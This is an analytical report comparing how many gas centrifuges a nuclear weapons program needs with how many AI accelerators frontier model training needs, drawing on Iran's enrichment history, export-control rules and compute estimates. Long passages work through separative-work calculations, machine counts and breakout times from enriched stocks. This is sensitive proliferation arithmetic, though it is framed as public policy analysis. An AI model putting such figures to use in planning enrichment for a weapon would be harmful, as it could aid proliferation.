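# How many centrifuges make a bomb program, and how many AI chips make a frontier model

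## What centrifuges and AI accelerators do, and why numbers matter

Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a license for it. Governments apply them to gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium for reactors and bombs, and the United States now also applies them to AI accelerators, the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. A state that wants its first nuclear weapon needs hundreds to thousands of centrifuges. A developer that wants to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, needs tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators. That is roughly a hundred times as many machines, which raises the question of whether a program that needs more of them is easier to stop by keeping them from a particular state.

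A larger order takes more money, more freight and more people who might talk. A smuggler who gets a thousand machines across a border may have supplied a bomb program, but would have hardly started on a frontier model. However, the size of an order matters only in relation to the size of the market. Centrifuges have almost no open market, while accelerators are an ordinary commercial product. By May 2026, the world's AI computing power equaled around 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an article from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. A hundred thousand chips would be half of one percent of that, so a program can need a great many chips and still need only a small share of those in circulation.

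### Enriching uranium

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, a substance in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that go on to split others. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call producing it the most difficult step in building a weapon. A state can make plutonium-239 in a reactor, or it can enrich natural uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium is only 0.7 percent uranium-235. The other 99.3 percent is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment is difficult because the two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so no reagent will separate them, and the process has to rely on a mass difference of three neutrons.

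A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by their difference in mass. It is a hollow cylinder that spins at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more, according to *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, a May 2026 explainer by the physicist Holdren. Operators feed it uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous compound of uranium. The spin presses the heavier molecules slightly harder against the wall, so the gas near the axis becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. The richer and poorer gas leave in separate streams.

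A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly. Wood and colleagues give a typical separation factor of 1.2 to 1.5, meaning that the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the richer stream is that many times the ratio in the poorer one. Reactor fuel is 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and weapon-grade uranium is about 90 percent. Reaching weapon-grade from natural uranium requires raising the ratio more than a thousandfold, so engineers connect centrifuges into a cascade. The gas is enriched further at each stage in the series, and running machines in parallel lets the cascade handle more gas. Even with first-generation centrifuges, 30 to 40 stages are enough to reach weapon-grade. Iran used a single cascade of 164 machines when it began producing enriched uranium in 2006, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2023).

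Centrifuges differ so much that counting them is a crude way to describe a plant, so the industry uses separative work units (SWU). These measure the effort of sorting isotopes, not energy. The number of SWU a task requires depends on how much material goes in and comes out and how enriched each stream is. By Holdren's figures, a kilogram of reactor fuel at 5 percent enrichment takes about 7 SWU, and a kilogram of uranium at 93 percent, the level weapon designers are said to prefer, takes about 200. A centrifuge's capacity is measured in SWU per year. It is roughly 0.8 for the IR-1, Iran's oldest model, and 50 for a modern commercial machine in Europe or the United States.

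Bomb designers keep secret how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, so public discussion relies on the "significant quantity" defined by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants. This is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". For highly enriched uranium (20 percent or above), it is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, argues that the agency uses this figure to plan how often to inspect, and that it is not the minimum for a bomb, though writers often treat it as one. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, on a budget that Moore describes as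 chronically short. The significant quantity is therefore a convenient unit for counting material, but a poor guide to how little a competent designer would need.

### Training and running a model

An AI accelerator is a chip that multiplies and adds many numbers at once, very fast. These operations make up most of an AI model's computation. In a training run, a developer links thousands of these chips for weeks or months. The chips repeatedly pass examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and slightly adjust the billions of numbers inside it. The result is a file of the adjusted numbers, which are called the model's weights.

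The computation in a training run is measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The H100 peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, though no real run keeps its chips at their peak throughout. Enrichment is closely analogous, with the total work measured in SWU and a centrifuge's capacity in SWU per year. In both cases, fewer machines can do the same work if they run for longer. A thousand centrifuges running for a year do the same separative work as two thousand running for six months. Any estimate of how many machines a program needs therefore depends on a deadline, even if it is unstated.

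Like centrifuges, AI chips differ in performance, so analysts convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI (2026) divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is worth about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100e. The measure ignores how fast a chip moves data to and from memory and to neighboring chips. Nvidia's H800, a variant made for the Chinese market, has the H100's peak speed but slower connections, so it counts as one H100e even though it does less in a large training run.

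A developer needs more chips than the final training run alone would require. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three developers spent on computing for research and development with what the final runs of their released models would have cost. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs took about 10 percent of some $5 billion. The shares were about 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that had disclosed their finances to go public in Hong Kong. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. The final runs' share of the arithmetic is probably somewhat higher than their share of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Still, a developer with only enough chips for the final run would have to get it right without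 experimenting first.

A trained model needs chips every time someone asks it a question, whereas a finished bomb needs no more centrifuges. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2025 the company split its computing roughly evenly between research and development and answering those users. A state that wants a model for a few hundred analysts would need little computing to run it, but one that wants AI throughout its economy or armed forces may need more computing to run the model than to train it.

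### What counts as success

How many machines are enough depends on what they are meant to achieve. In this report, a program's strategic effect is the point at which it changes what a state can do. People who argue about export controls often have different points in mind.

A first nuclear weapon requires a fixed amount of enrichment, which is small by industrial standards. Holdren calculates that the centrifuges needed to fuel one large power reactor could instead enrich uranium for 15 to 30 bombs a year, depending on how efficiently the bomb design uses it. Before the American strikes of June 2025, Iran's plants lacked the capacity to fuel the country's single power reactor, yet even at the low end of the estimates they could in theory have enriched enough uranium for about six bombs of the simplest type a year. An arsenal takes more centrifuges or more time, and a state that has built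 its first bomb without being stopped can usually take the time. Controls that keep a plant small will therefore slow the growth of an arsenal much more surely than they will prevent a first weapon.

AI has no obvious counterpart to the first bomb. "Frontier" is a relative term, so a developer that wants to lead must keep up with rivals who are also buying chips. At the end of 2025, the five American developers that Epoch AI tracks each had access to the equivalent of roughly 0.6 to 1.7 million H100 chips, and OpenAI's computing power had quadrupled in each of the previous two years. A fleet large enough to lead in 2023 would be far too small to lead now. If the lead is what matters, a control can work without stopping any program, as long as it makes one side's computing power grow more slowly than the other's.

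Following the leaders closely is much cheaper than leading. Followers learn from publications and rumor which ideas work, and they can train on the output of the leaders' models, so in principle they can skip many of the leaders' expensive experiments. Denain and Wu found mixed evidence for this. MiniMax's larger share of spending on final training runs fits the explanation, but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to settle it. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about four months in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In cyber skills, such as hacking, the gap was six to seven months in October, and the leading open-weight model came from Z.ai, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Z.ai had spent $216 million on research computing in the year to mid-2025, less than a twentieth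 of what OpenAI spent in 2024. Those figures are now out of date, but that probably doesn't account for such a large difference.

A third possibility is that a state needs only a specific ability that frontier models acquired a few years ago, such as finding flaws in other people's software, and doesn't need to be near the frontier. The AI case then starts to resemble the first bomb, with a fixed target that a state either reaches or does not. Unlike the bomb, though, this target gets easier to reach. A lab with a million H100e could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. A state may not even have to train a model, because Epoch AI warned in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* that whatever appears at the frontier is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in under a year.

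The answer to the opening question therefore depends on what a state wants. Needing a hundred thousand machines is a real obstacle to a state that wants to lead in AI, a smaller one to a state content to follow, and perhaps none to a state that wants what the leaders could do three years ago.

### Who controls the machines

Many governments made the nuclear rules together. The Zangger Committee, a group of parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty that first met in 1971, keeps a "trigger list" of nuclear materials and specially designed equipment. Exporting anything on the list to a state without nuclear weapons triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards (inspection and accounting) on the nuclear material involved. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines date from 1978, has its own trigger list and a second list of dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses but could also make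 a major contribution to a bomb. Both groups are separate from the IAEA, and each member applies the lists through its own export licensing. A UN resolution requires all other states to have export controls too. Wood and colleagues thought the resolution was an important step but hard to carry out in countries short of money.

The rules on AI chips are closer to one country's law. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring export licenses for advanced chips, the computers that contain them and some chipmaking equipment, under its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). American rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025, never took effect in practice. In January 2026, the Bureau agreed to consider, case by case, sales to China of chips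 up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, but the ban on the most advanced chips stayed in place, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

The latest change concerns chips that never enter China, because companies there can rent computing power from data centers in other countries. Uranium enrichment can be rented too, and states with reactors often find this cheaper than building a plant. But an enrichment customer gets back a heavy cylinder of material that inspectors can count, while a company that rents chips gets back a file. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, therefore requires a license for advanced chips bound for any data center that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries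 under a US arms embargo. It also adds a license requirement for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion, the redirection of goods from their declared buyer to a forbidden one.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, a tiny fraction of the number needed for a frontier training run.

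## How many centrifuges a nuclear weapon takes

A state that starts from natural uranium needs about 4,900 of Iran's oldest centrifuges to produce enough material for one weapon a year, or about 590 of the best model that Iran has built in quantity. If the state already has a stock of highly enriched uranium, a single cascade of fewer than 200 machines is enough. These numbers all come from the same short calculation. When published estimates disagree, the analysts have usually put different assumptions into it.

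### From separative work to machines

An enrichment plant takes in a feed and divides it into an enriched product and a depleted waste, which the industry calls tails. Let F, P and W be the masses of feed, product and waste in kilograms, and let f, p and w be the share of uranium-235 in each. No uranium disappears, so F = P + W, and the uranium-235 has to balance too, so F × f = P × p + W × w. It follows that each kilogram of product takes (p − w) / (f − w) kilograms of feed. The separative work is then

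SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

where V is the "value function":

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V measures how well sorted a kilogram of uranium is. It is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches purity in either one. The separative work is the total value of what leaves the plant minus the total value of what went in. *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment* (Glaser 2008) explains that V takes this form because a machine's capacity should not depend on how enriched its feed is. Otherwise a centrifuge could not have a single rating in SWU per year.

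Iran Watch, a website that follows Iran's weapons programs, did this calculation after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. It assumes that a weapon takes 20 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, that the feed is 0.7 percent uranium-235, and that the waste still contains 0.3 percent. One kilogram of product then takes 224.25 kilograms of feed and leaves 223.25 kilograms of waste. The work required is the value of the waste (1,288.4) plus that of the product (1.8) minus that of the feed (1,095.6), or 194.6 SWU. Nearly all of it goes into separating a small amount of uranium-235 from a large amount of uranium-238. Twenty kilograms take about 3,900 SWU, and five weapons take 19,464 SWU and more than 22 tonnes of natural uranium.

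The number of machines follows by division:

machines = SWU needed / (SWU per machine per year × years)

An IR-1 produces 0.8 SWU a year, so one weapon a year takes about 4,900 of them, slightly fewer than the 5,060 that the 2015 nuclear deal let Iran run. It takes about 970 IR-2ms at 4 SWU each, or 590 IR-6s at 6.6 SWU each.

The IR-1's rating is the best supported of the three, because Iran Watch calculated it from years of production records at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. The IR-2m and the similar IR-4 are based on Pakistan's P-2 centrifuge, which Glaser rates at 5 to 6 SWU. Iran Watch lowers that to 4 for the Iranian machines. Iran claims about 10 for the IR-6, while Iran Watch inferred at least 6.6 from the amount of enriched uranium that two cascades must have supplied to other machines in 2022. Iran Watch suspects that some Iranian claims count kilograms of uranium hexafluoride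 instead of uranium, which makes a rating 1.47 times as high. Dividing 10 by 1.47 gives 6.8, so the two IR-6 figures may well describe the same performance. Goldston, in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, gets a lower figure from IAEA data, 912 SWU a year for a cascade of 175, or 5.2 per machine. That would raise the number of IR-6s needed from 590 to about 750. Iran has tested stronger machines, up to the IR-9 at 34 to 50 SWU, but in May 2025 it had installed only one IR-9, which was producing nothing.

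### Why published counts differ

Analysts disagree about how much uranium to allow for each bomb. Iran Watch allows 20 kilograms, which leaves a finished metal core of 16 kilograms after a fifth is lost in processing. According to *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025), the 16-kilogram figure comes from a design that circulated on the nuclear black market. Lincy and Milhollin add that some experts think as little as seven kilograms would be enough for a weaker explosion, which would cut the number of machines by more than half. Holdren's round figure for the simplest type of bomb is 50 kilograms, which requires 10,000 SWU, or 12,500 IR-1s running for a year.

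The IAEA's significant quantity, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, lies between these figures. That amount is contained in 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, which takes about 5,400 SWU to produce. Producing one such quantity a year requires about 6,800 IR-1s, 1,350 IR-2ms or 820 IR-6s. Albright and Burkhard, of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that analyzes IAEA reports, allow 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium for each weapon, a tenth less than the 27.8 kilograms for the IAEA's quantity.

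The number of centrifuges also depends on how much uranium-235 is left in the waste. A plant that extracts more of it needs less natural uranium but does more work for each kilogram of product. In 2009 the Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* gave 6,400 SWU for 27.8 kilograms, while Iran Watch's assumptions lead to 5,400. The balance yields the higher figure if the waste contains 0.2 percent uranium-235 instead of 0.3. A state with plenty of uranium and few centrifuges would accept richer waste. At 0.4 percent, according to the Washington Institute, a think tank, a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes only 170 SWU. For the same bomb and type of centrifuge, going from 0.2 to 0.4 percent therefore lowers the number of machines by about a quarter.

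Before Iran had much of a production record, the largest uncertainty was how much enrichment each centrifuge could do. In Arms Control Wonk's *More Fun With SWU* (2006), Jeffrey Lewis calculated 2.3 SWU per machine per year from an Iranian official's statement that 48,000 machines would make 30 tonnes of reactor fuel a year. Three years later, the Federation of American Scientists used 0.5, based on IAEA reports of actual production at Natanz, and concluded that a plant with 3,000 such machines would need more than four years to make enough material for one bomb. Making one weapon a year takes about 1,700 IR-1s with Lewis's rating and 20 kilograms per weapon, but 12,800 on the Federation's assumptions. These counts differ more than sevenfold, even though they use the same equation for the same machine. The later figure of 0.8 is much closer to the Federation's, so the early estimates from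 Iranian statements made the program look more dangerous than it was.

### Starting with enriched uranium

Most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning, when there is the most material to sort. Iran Watch's figures for one weapon start with 4,485 kilograms of natural uranium. Enriching it to roughly 5 percent leaves 427 kilograms, with the other nine tenths discarded as waste. Enriching that to roughly 60 percent leaves only 33 kilograms. A state that already has a stock at one of these levels can skip the work of reaching it.

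| Starting material | Feed per weapon | SWU per weapon | IR-1s for one weapon a year | IR-2ms | IR-6s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 4,485 kg | 3,893 | 4,900 | 970 | 590 |
| Up to 5% uranium-235 | 427 kg | 1,197 | 1,500 | 300 | 180 |
| Up to 60% uranium-235 | 33 kg | 112 | 140 | 28 | 17 |

The work needed for five weapons falls from 19,464 SWU to 5,987 if the uranium starts at 5 percent enrichment, and to 561 if it starts at 60 percent. More than two thirds of the work has therefore already been done at 5 percent, and 97 percent of it at 60 percent. Press reports of enrichment percentages easily mislead because 5 percent sounds like a small start and 60 percent like a halfway point.

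Iran groups its centrifuges in cascades of 164 or 174, so the practical minimum is one cascade rather than 17 machines. At Iran Watch's ratings, a cascade of 174 IR-6s would turn uranium enriched to 60 percent into enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb in about 36 days. Goldston's estimate is 25 days, even though he rates the machines lower and assumes more uranium per weapon. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) estimated that Iran could make enough for a bomb in about a week with four cascades of advanced machines.

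Goldston's time is shorter because his figure implies that more uranium-235 is left in the waste. He calculates that enriching Iran's whole 60 percent stock to weapons grade takes 564 SWU and yields enough for nine weapons. Iran Watch gives almost exactly the same figure for five weapons. The balance gives 564 SWU if the waste still contains about 20 percent uranium-235. This discards highly enriched material but saves work. Iran Watch assumes that operators strip the waste down to 0.3 percent, as a commercial plant would, but a state in a hurry has no reason to do that.

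Export controls on centrifuges are therefore most effective early, when they can keep a state with only natural uranium from assembling the thousands of older machines, or hundreds of newer ones, needed for a first weapon. Once the state has a few hundred kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, so little enrichment remains that the size of the stock matters far more than the number of machines.

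### Trading machines for time

Iran Watch also worked out how long secret plants of different sizes would take to make the material for five weapons. It assumed each plant had a mix of IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6 centrifuges similar to Iran's before the strikes. The largest plant, with 3,132 centrifuges, would have a capacity of about 14,300 SWU a year.

| Centrifuges at the plant | From natural uranium | From up to 5% | From up to 60% |
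|---|---|---|---|
| 3,132 | 496 days | 153 days | 15 days |
| 1,566 | 992 days | 305 days | 29 days |
| 1,044 | 1,535 days | 473 days | 45 days |

A plant with half as many centrifuges takes twice as long, but being small has no other disadvantage as long as the plant has complete cascades. Three plants of 1,044 centrifuges do about as well as one of 3,132, and a state that splits its machines this way doesn't lose all of them if an enemy finds one site. Starting from natural uranium, the largest plant would take about 100 days to produce enough material for a first weapon, and the smallest about ten months.

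A state that can get only a third of the centrifuges it wants can therefore still build a bomb, but later. How much the delay helps governments trying to stop it depends on how they use the time. Iran Watch assumes that each extra day carries some risk that an insider will talk or a mistake will reveal the site, so a slower program is more likely to be discovered. This matters little if the state starts with uranium enriched to 60 percent, because even the smallest plant then needs only six or seven weeks to enrich enough for all five weapons.

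These are minimum times. Iran Watch excludes the time needed to build the plant and install the centrifuges, and it assumes that every centrifuge runs continuously at its rated capacity.

### Installed machines and working machines

Iran's first centrifuge model, the IR-1, broke often. La Radioactivité's *Technical Challenges*, part of a French educational site, describes early IR-1s that failed so violently that they turned to powder. Even when they ran, they did less than their design allowed. Glaser gives 2 to 3 SWU a year for the P-1, the Pakistani machine that Iran copied as the IR-1, while Natanz got 0.8 from each machine. Iran therefore needed about three times as many centrifuges as a competent operator of the same design. One possible cause, which Lewis mentioned in 2006, is that impurities in Iran's uranium hexafluoride were interfering with the machines.

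A centrifuge that crashes can also wreck its neighbors, which the Institute for Science and International Security (2025) calls "fratricide" in its analysis of the IAEA's February 2025 report. Iran had just announced a single cascade of 1,152 IR-6s, more than six times the usual size. The Institute was unsure whether this showed confidence or overconfidence.

In late 2009 and early 2010, Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz because of damage from the Stuxnet malware, according to NTI's *Natanz Enrichment Complex*. At 0.8 SWU a year each, 1,000 IR-1s do about a fifth of the enrichment needed for one weapon a year. Some officials in the Obama administration thought the attack had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years, while other assessments stressed how quickly the plant recovered. The Institute for Science and International Security (2011) found that the number of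 machines enriching uranium fell from 5,000 in the spring of 2009 to fewer than 4,000 around the turn of the year, then rose to about 6,000 by early 2011, more than before the damage. This supports the assessments that stressed recovery, but it doesn't disprove the officials' estimate, because they were comparing Iran's progress with the faster growth they had expected without Stuxnet.

A count of installed machines will therefore overstate what a plant can do. In 2011 Natanz had about 8,000 centrifuges installed and 6,000 enriching, and the IAEA warned that even some of those 6,000 might be idle. In early 2025 Iran had about 58,800 SWU a year of installed capacity and was using about 43,800. In both cases, about three quarters of what was installed was in use. Some of the idle machines were probably new ones that Iran had not yet started, so breakage explains only part of the gap. Still,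 at that rate, a state that wanted 4,900 working IR-1s would have to install about 6,500 and then keep making replacements.

### The plants that states have built

Iran's program grew well past the minimum. By April 2007 it was running 1,312 machines at Natanz and hoped to have 50,000 within two to four years, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran* (2007). Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* records a complete unit of 18 cascades that November, or about 2,950 machines if each cascade had the usual 164. By June 2014, according to Iran Watch, the main plant at Natanz held 15,420 IR-1s and 1,008 IR-2ms. By May 2025 Iran had installed almost 22,000 centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow, still less than half the 50,000 it had hoped for, and was enriching uranium with about 18,000 of them. Fordow, an underground plant designed for about 3,000 machines, held 2,786.

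Much less is known about North Korea. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told its board in March 2026 that plants at Yongbyon and Kangson were still operating (Kumar, 2026, *IAEA chief says N. Korea continues uranium enrichment, voices 'serious concern'*). Inspectors have been out of the country since 2009 and cannot count the machines. The best-known figure comes from November 2010, when North Korean officials showed the Yongbyon plant to the American scientist Siegfried Hecker and told him that it had 2,000 centrifuges and a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year. Each machine would then have a capacity of 4 SWU a year, about the same as the IR-2m. Hecker could not check the claim, which is now 16 years old.

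The table's last column shows how many weapons' worth of material each plant could in theory have made per year from natural uranium, assuming 3,893 SWU per weapon and Iran Watch's ratings.

| Plant and date | Installed | Enriching | Weapons' worth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, April 2007 | n/a | 1,312 | 0.3 |
| Natanz, November 2007 | about 2,950 | about 2,950 | 0.6 |
| Natanz, spring 2009 | n/a | 5,000 | 1 |
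| Natanz, October 2011 | about 8,000 | about 6,000 | 1.2 |
| Natanz main plant, June 2014 | 16,428 | n/a | 4.2 if all ran |
| Natanz, May 2025 | 19,165 | 15,751 | 12 |
| Fordow, May 2025 | 2,786 | 2,264 | 2.3 |
| Yongbyon, North Korea, November 2010 | 2,000 (official claim) | n/a | 2.1 |
| Kangson, North Korea | no official count | n/a | unknown |

By about 2009, three years after its first cascade began producing, Natanz had the capacity to enrich enough uranium for one weapon a year. Almost all the centrifuges Iran installed later went beyond what a first weapon required. They made an arsenal possible and cut the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb from about a year to days. The plants enriched uranium for reactors and, from 2021, to as much as 60 percent, but the IAEA never found that Iran had accumulated any weapon-grade uranium. The last column therefore shows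 capacity rather than actual production.

### Iran since the strikes

The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or disabled all of Iran's installed centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2025). For the first time in more than 15 years, the Institute declined to estimate how soon Iran could make enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb. Iran Watch was more cautious, because Iran may be able to salvage some of the roughly 3,900 advanced centrifuges that were installed but not running. A sudden loss of power can wreck a spinning centrifuge but would not have wrecked these. Iran may also have centrifuges that it never installed. If its factories made 10 percent more advanced centrifuges than appeared at the declared plants after February 2021, it would have about 1,300 in storage. The two assessments are compatible, since a disabled centrifuge can sometimes be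 repaired and the Institute counted only machines at known sites.

Inspectors lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021. In June 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) acknowledged that the agency could give no information on how many centrifuges Iran has or whether it is making more. The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent when the bombing began, enough for roughly 9 to 14 bombs, depending on assumptions about waste and weapon size. Nobody outside Iran can now say publicly how much of it is usable. The United States and Israel attacked again from February 28, 2026, hitting Natanz and other sites.

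Iranian officials say the damage has stopped Iran from enriching uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, but the IAEA cannot confirm this. In November 2026 the agency was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. They still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran has not let them return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, and since the attacks of February 2026 they have inspected only the power reactor at Bushehr, most recently in September. Iran has told the agency that talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while the American president threatens further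 attacks, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

Iran's ability to build a bomb with what survived depends far more on its stock of enriched uranium than on its centrifuges. Holdren supposes that Iran has a quarter of its uranium enriched to 60 percent and 1 percent of its former centrifuges, or a little over 200. He gives these centrifuges a capacity of at least 1,000 SWU a year, enough to produce about 70 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 percent, or three weapons' worth, in four and a half months. To reach that capacity, most of them would have to be newer models. At the low end of his estimates for the old fleet, 1 percent would provide about 600 SWU a year and take seven or eight months to produce the same amount, so even then the loss of 99 percent of its centrifuges would not by itself keep Iran from a bomb.

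All of these counts cover only the production of enriched uranium hexafluoride. Iran would still have to convert it to metal, shape the metal into a core, and have explosives, detonators and firing equipment that work together. Holdren estimates that making weapons would take a month to a year once the material is ready. Iran Watch cites pre-strike estimates of a few months to two years. The strikes have probably lengthened the process, since they killed several senior scientists and damaged the buildings at Isfahan where Iran had planned to make uranium metal. But a state can prepare the other components while its centrifuges are still running, in laboratories that are much harder to find than an enrichment plant.

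## How many accelerators a frontier model takes

The final training run of a leading 2026 model probably takes 160,000 to 325,000 H100s for three months. A model close behind the leaders can be trained on 4,000 to 8,000, and one that matches the leaders of 2023 needs fewer than 2,000. Developers also need chips for experiments and for answering users, so the largest fleets now exceed a million H100-equivalents.

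### From training compute to chips

A language model learns from text that software has cut into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), then about four more to work out how the parameter should change. This gives the usual rule of thumb:

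training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The rule counts only active parameters because many large models are now "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many blocks, called experts. LongCat 2.0, a 2026 model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses an average of 48 billion for each token. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, multiplies 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion to get 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If every parameter had been active for every token, the total would have been 33 times as high. The rule leaves out some work, such as routing tokens to experts, so Cunningham treats the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

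The number of chips then follows by division, as it did for centrifuges:

chips = training compute / (peak speed × utilization × time)

Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 running at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second does about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so completing the run in that time takes about 160,000 of them. The H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so 80,000 are enough.

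A developer cannot simply choose the lower number, because arithmetic with fewer bits is less precise and rounding errors can spoil a run. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trains its models in 8-bit arithmetic, but Denain and Wu found only one model trained that way among those they studied from MiniMax and Z.ai. Utilization matters just as much. For H800s, the slower-connected chips that Nvidia made for China, Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent in the main phase of training. At 15 percent, Grok 4's run would need about 430,000 chips in 16-bit arithmetic.

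Epoch AI separately estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million. That equals 114,000 H100s running for 90 days, which is between the 8-bit and 16-bit answers. It implies that the chips ran at 57 percent of their 16-bit peak, which would be unusually high, or 29 percent of their 8-bit peak. Either xAI used 8-bit arithmetic for part of the work or one of the two estimates is off. Both rest largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague.

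Outside analysts estimate that the leading models of spring 2026 took roughly 10²⁷ FLOP to train, twice as much as Grok 4. They infer this from the size of the companies' chip fleets, so it is closer to an informed guess than a measurement. A run of that size takes about 325,000 H100s for 90 days in 16-bit arithmetic, or 160,000 in 8-bit. In late 2025, Epoch AI's Josh You gave a similar figure of at least 200,000 in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, though he did not expect such a run before 2027. The Blackwell chips Nvidia now sells are worth about 2.5 H100e each, so about 64,000 of them could do the 8-bit run.

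### Runs that needed far less

Several well-known models were trained with a small fraction of Grok 4's compute. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are outside estimates, and so are Kimi K3's compute and LongCat's training duration.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10²⁵ | about 25,000 A100s | 90–100 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,048 H800s | 57 days |
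| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 114,000 H100s, if over 90 days | not disclosed |
| LongCat 2.0 (2026) | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | more than 50,000 Chinese chips | about 33 days |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | not disclosed | not disclosed |

DeepSeek-V3, which beat the original GPT-4 on most benchmarks, became famous for using only 2,048 chips in training. According to DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024, the model had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 2.8 million H800-hours. This figure excludes the company's earlier research and experiments, a qualification that many press accounts omitted.

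LongCat took about three times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 but 25 times as many chips. Meituan probably finished sooner, which explains part of the difference. The rest is because each of Meituan's chips, by Cunningham's estimates, did only about a fifth as much useful work per day as an H800. Meituan did not name the chip but said it had less memory than an H800, which rules out Huawei's newer models and suggests the Ascend 910B or something similar. Cunningham assumes 30 percent utilization, as Huawei reported for a run on about 6,000 Ascend chips, and that failures and restarts took up 25 to 60 percent of the elapsed time. Meituan has not published its utilization, duration or failure rate.

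The LongCat run shows that a Chinese company can keep 50,000 domestic chips working on one model, but the model performs well below the leaders. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a better example of how little compute a strong model needs. Western commentators have called it frontier-class. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but activates only 104 billion per token, by sending each token through 16 of its 896 experts. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used, so Cunningham assumes the same 35 trillion tokens as LongCat and estimates 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Twice as much text would double the estimate, to a tenth of Grok 4's.

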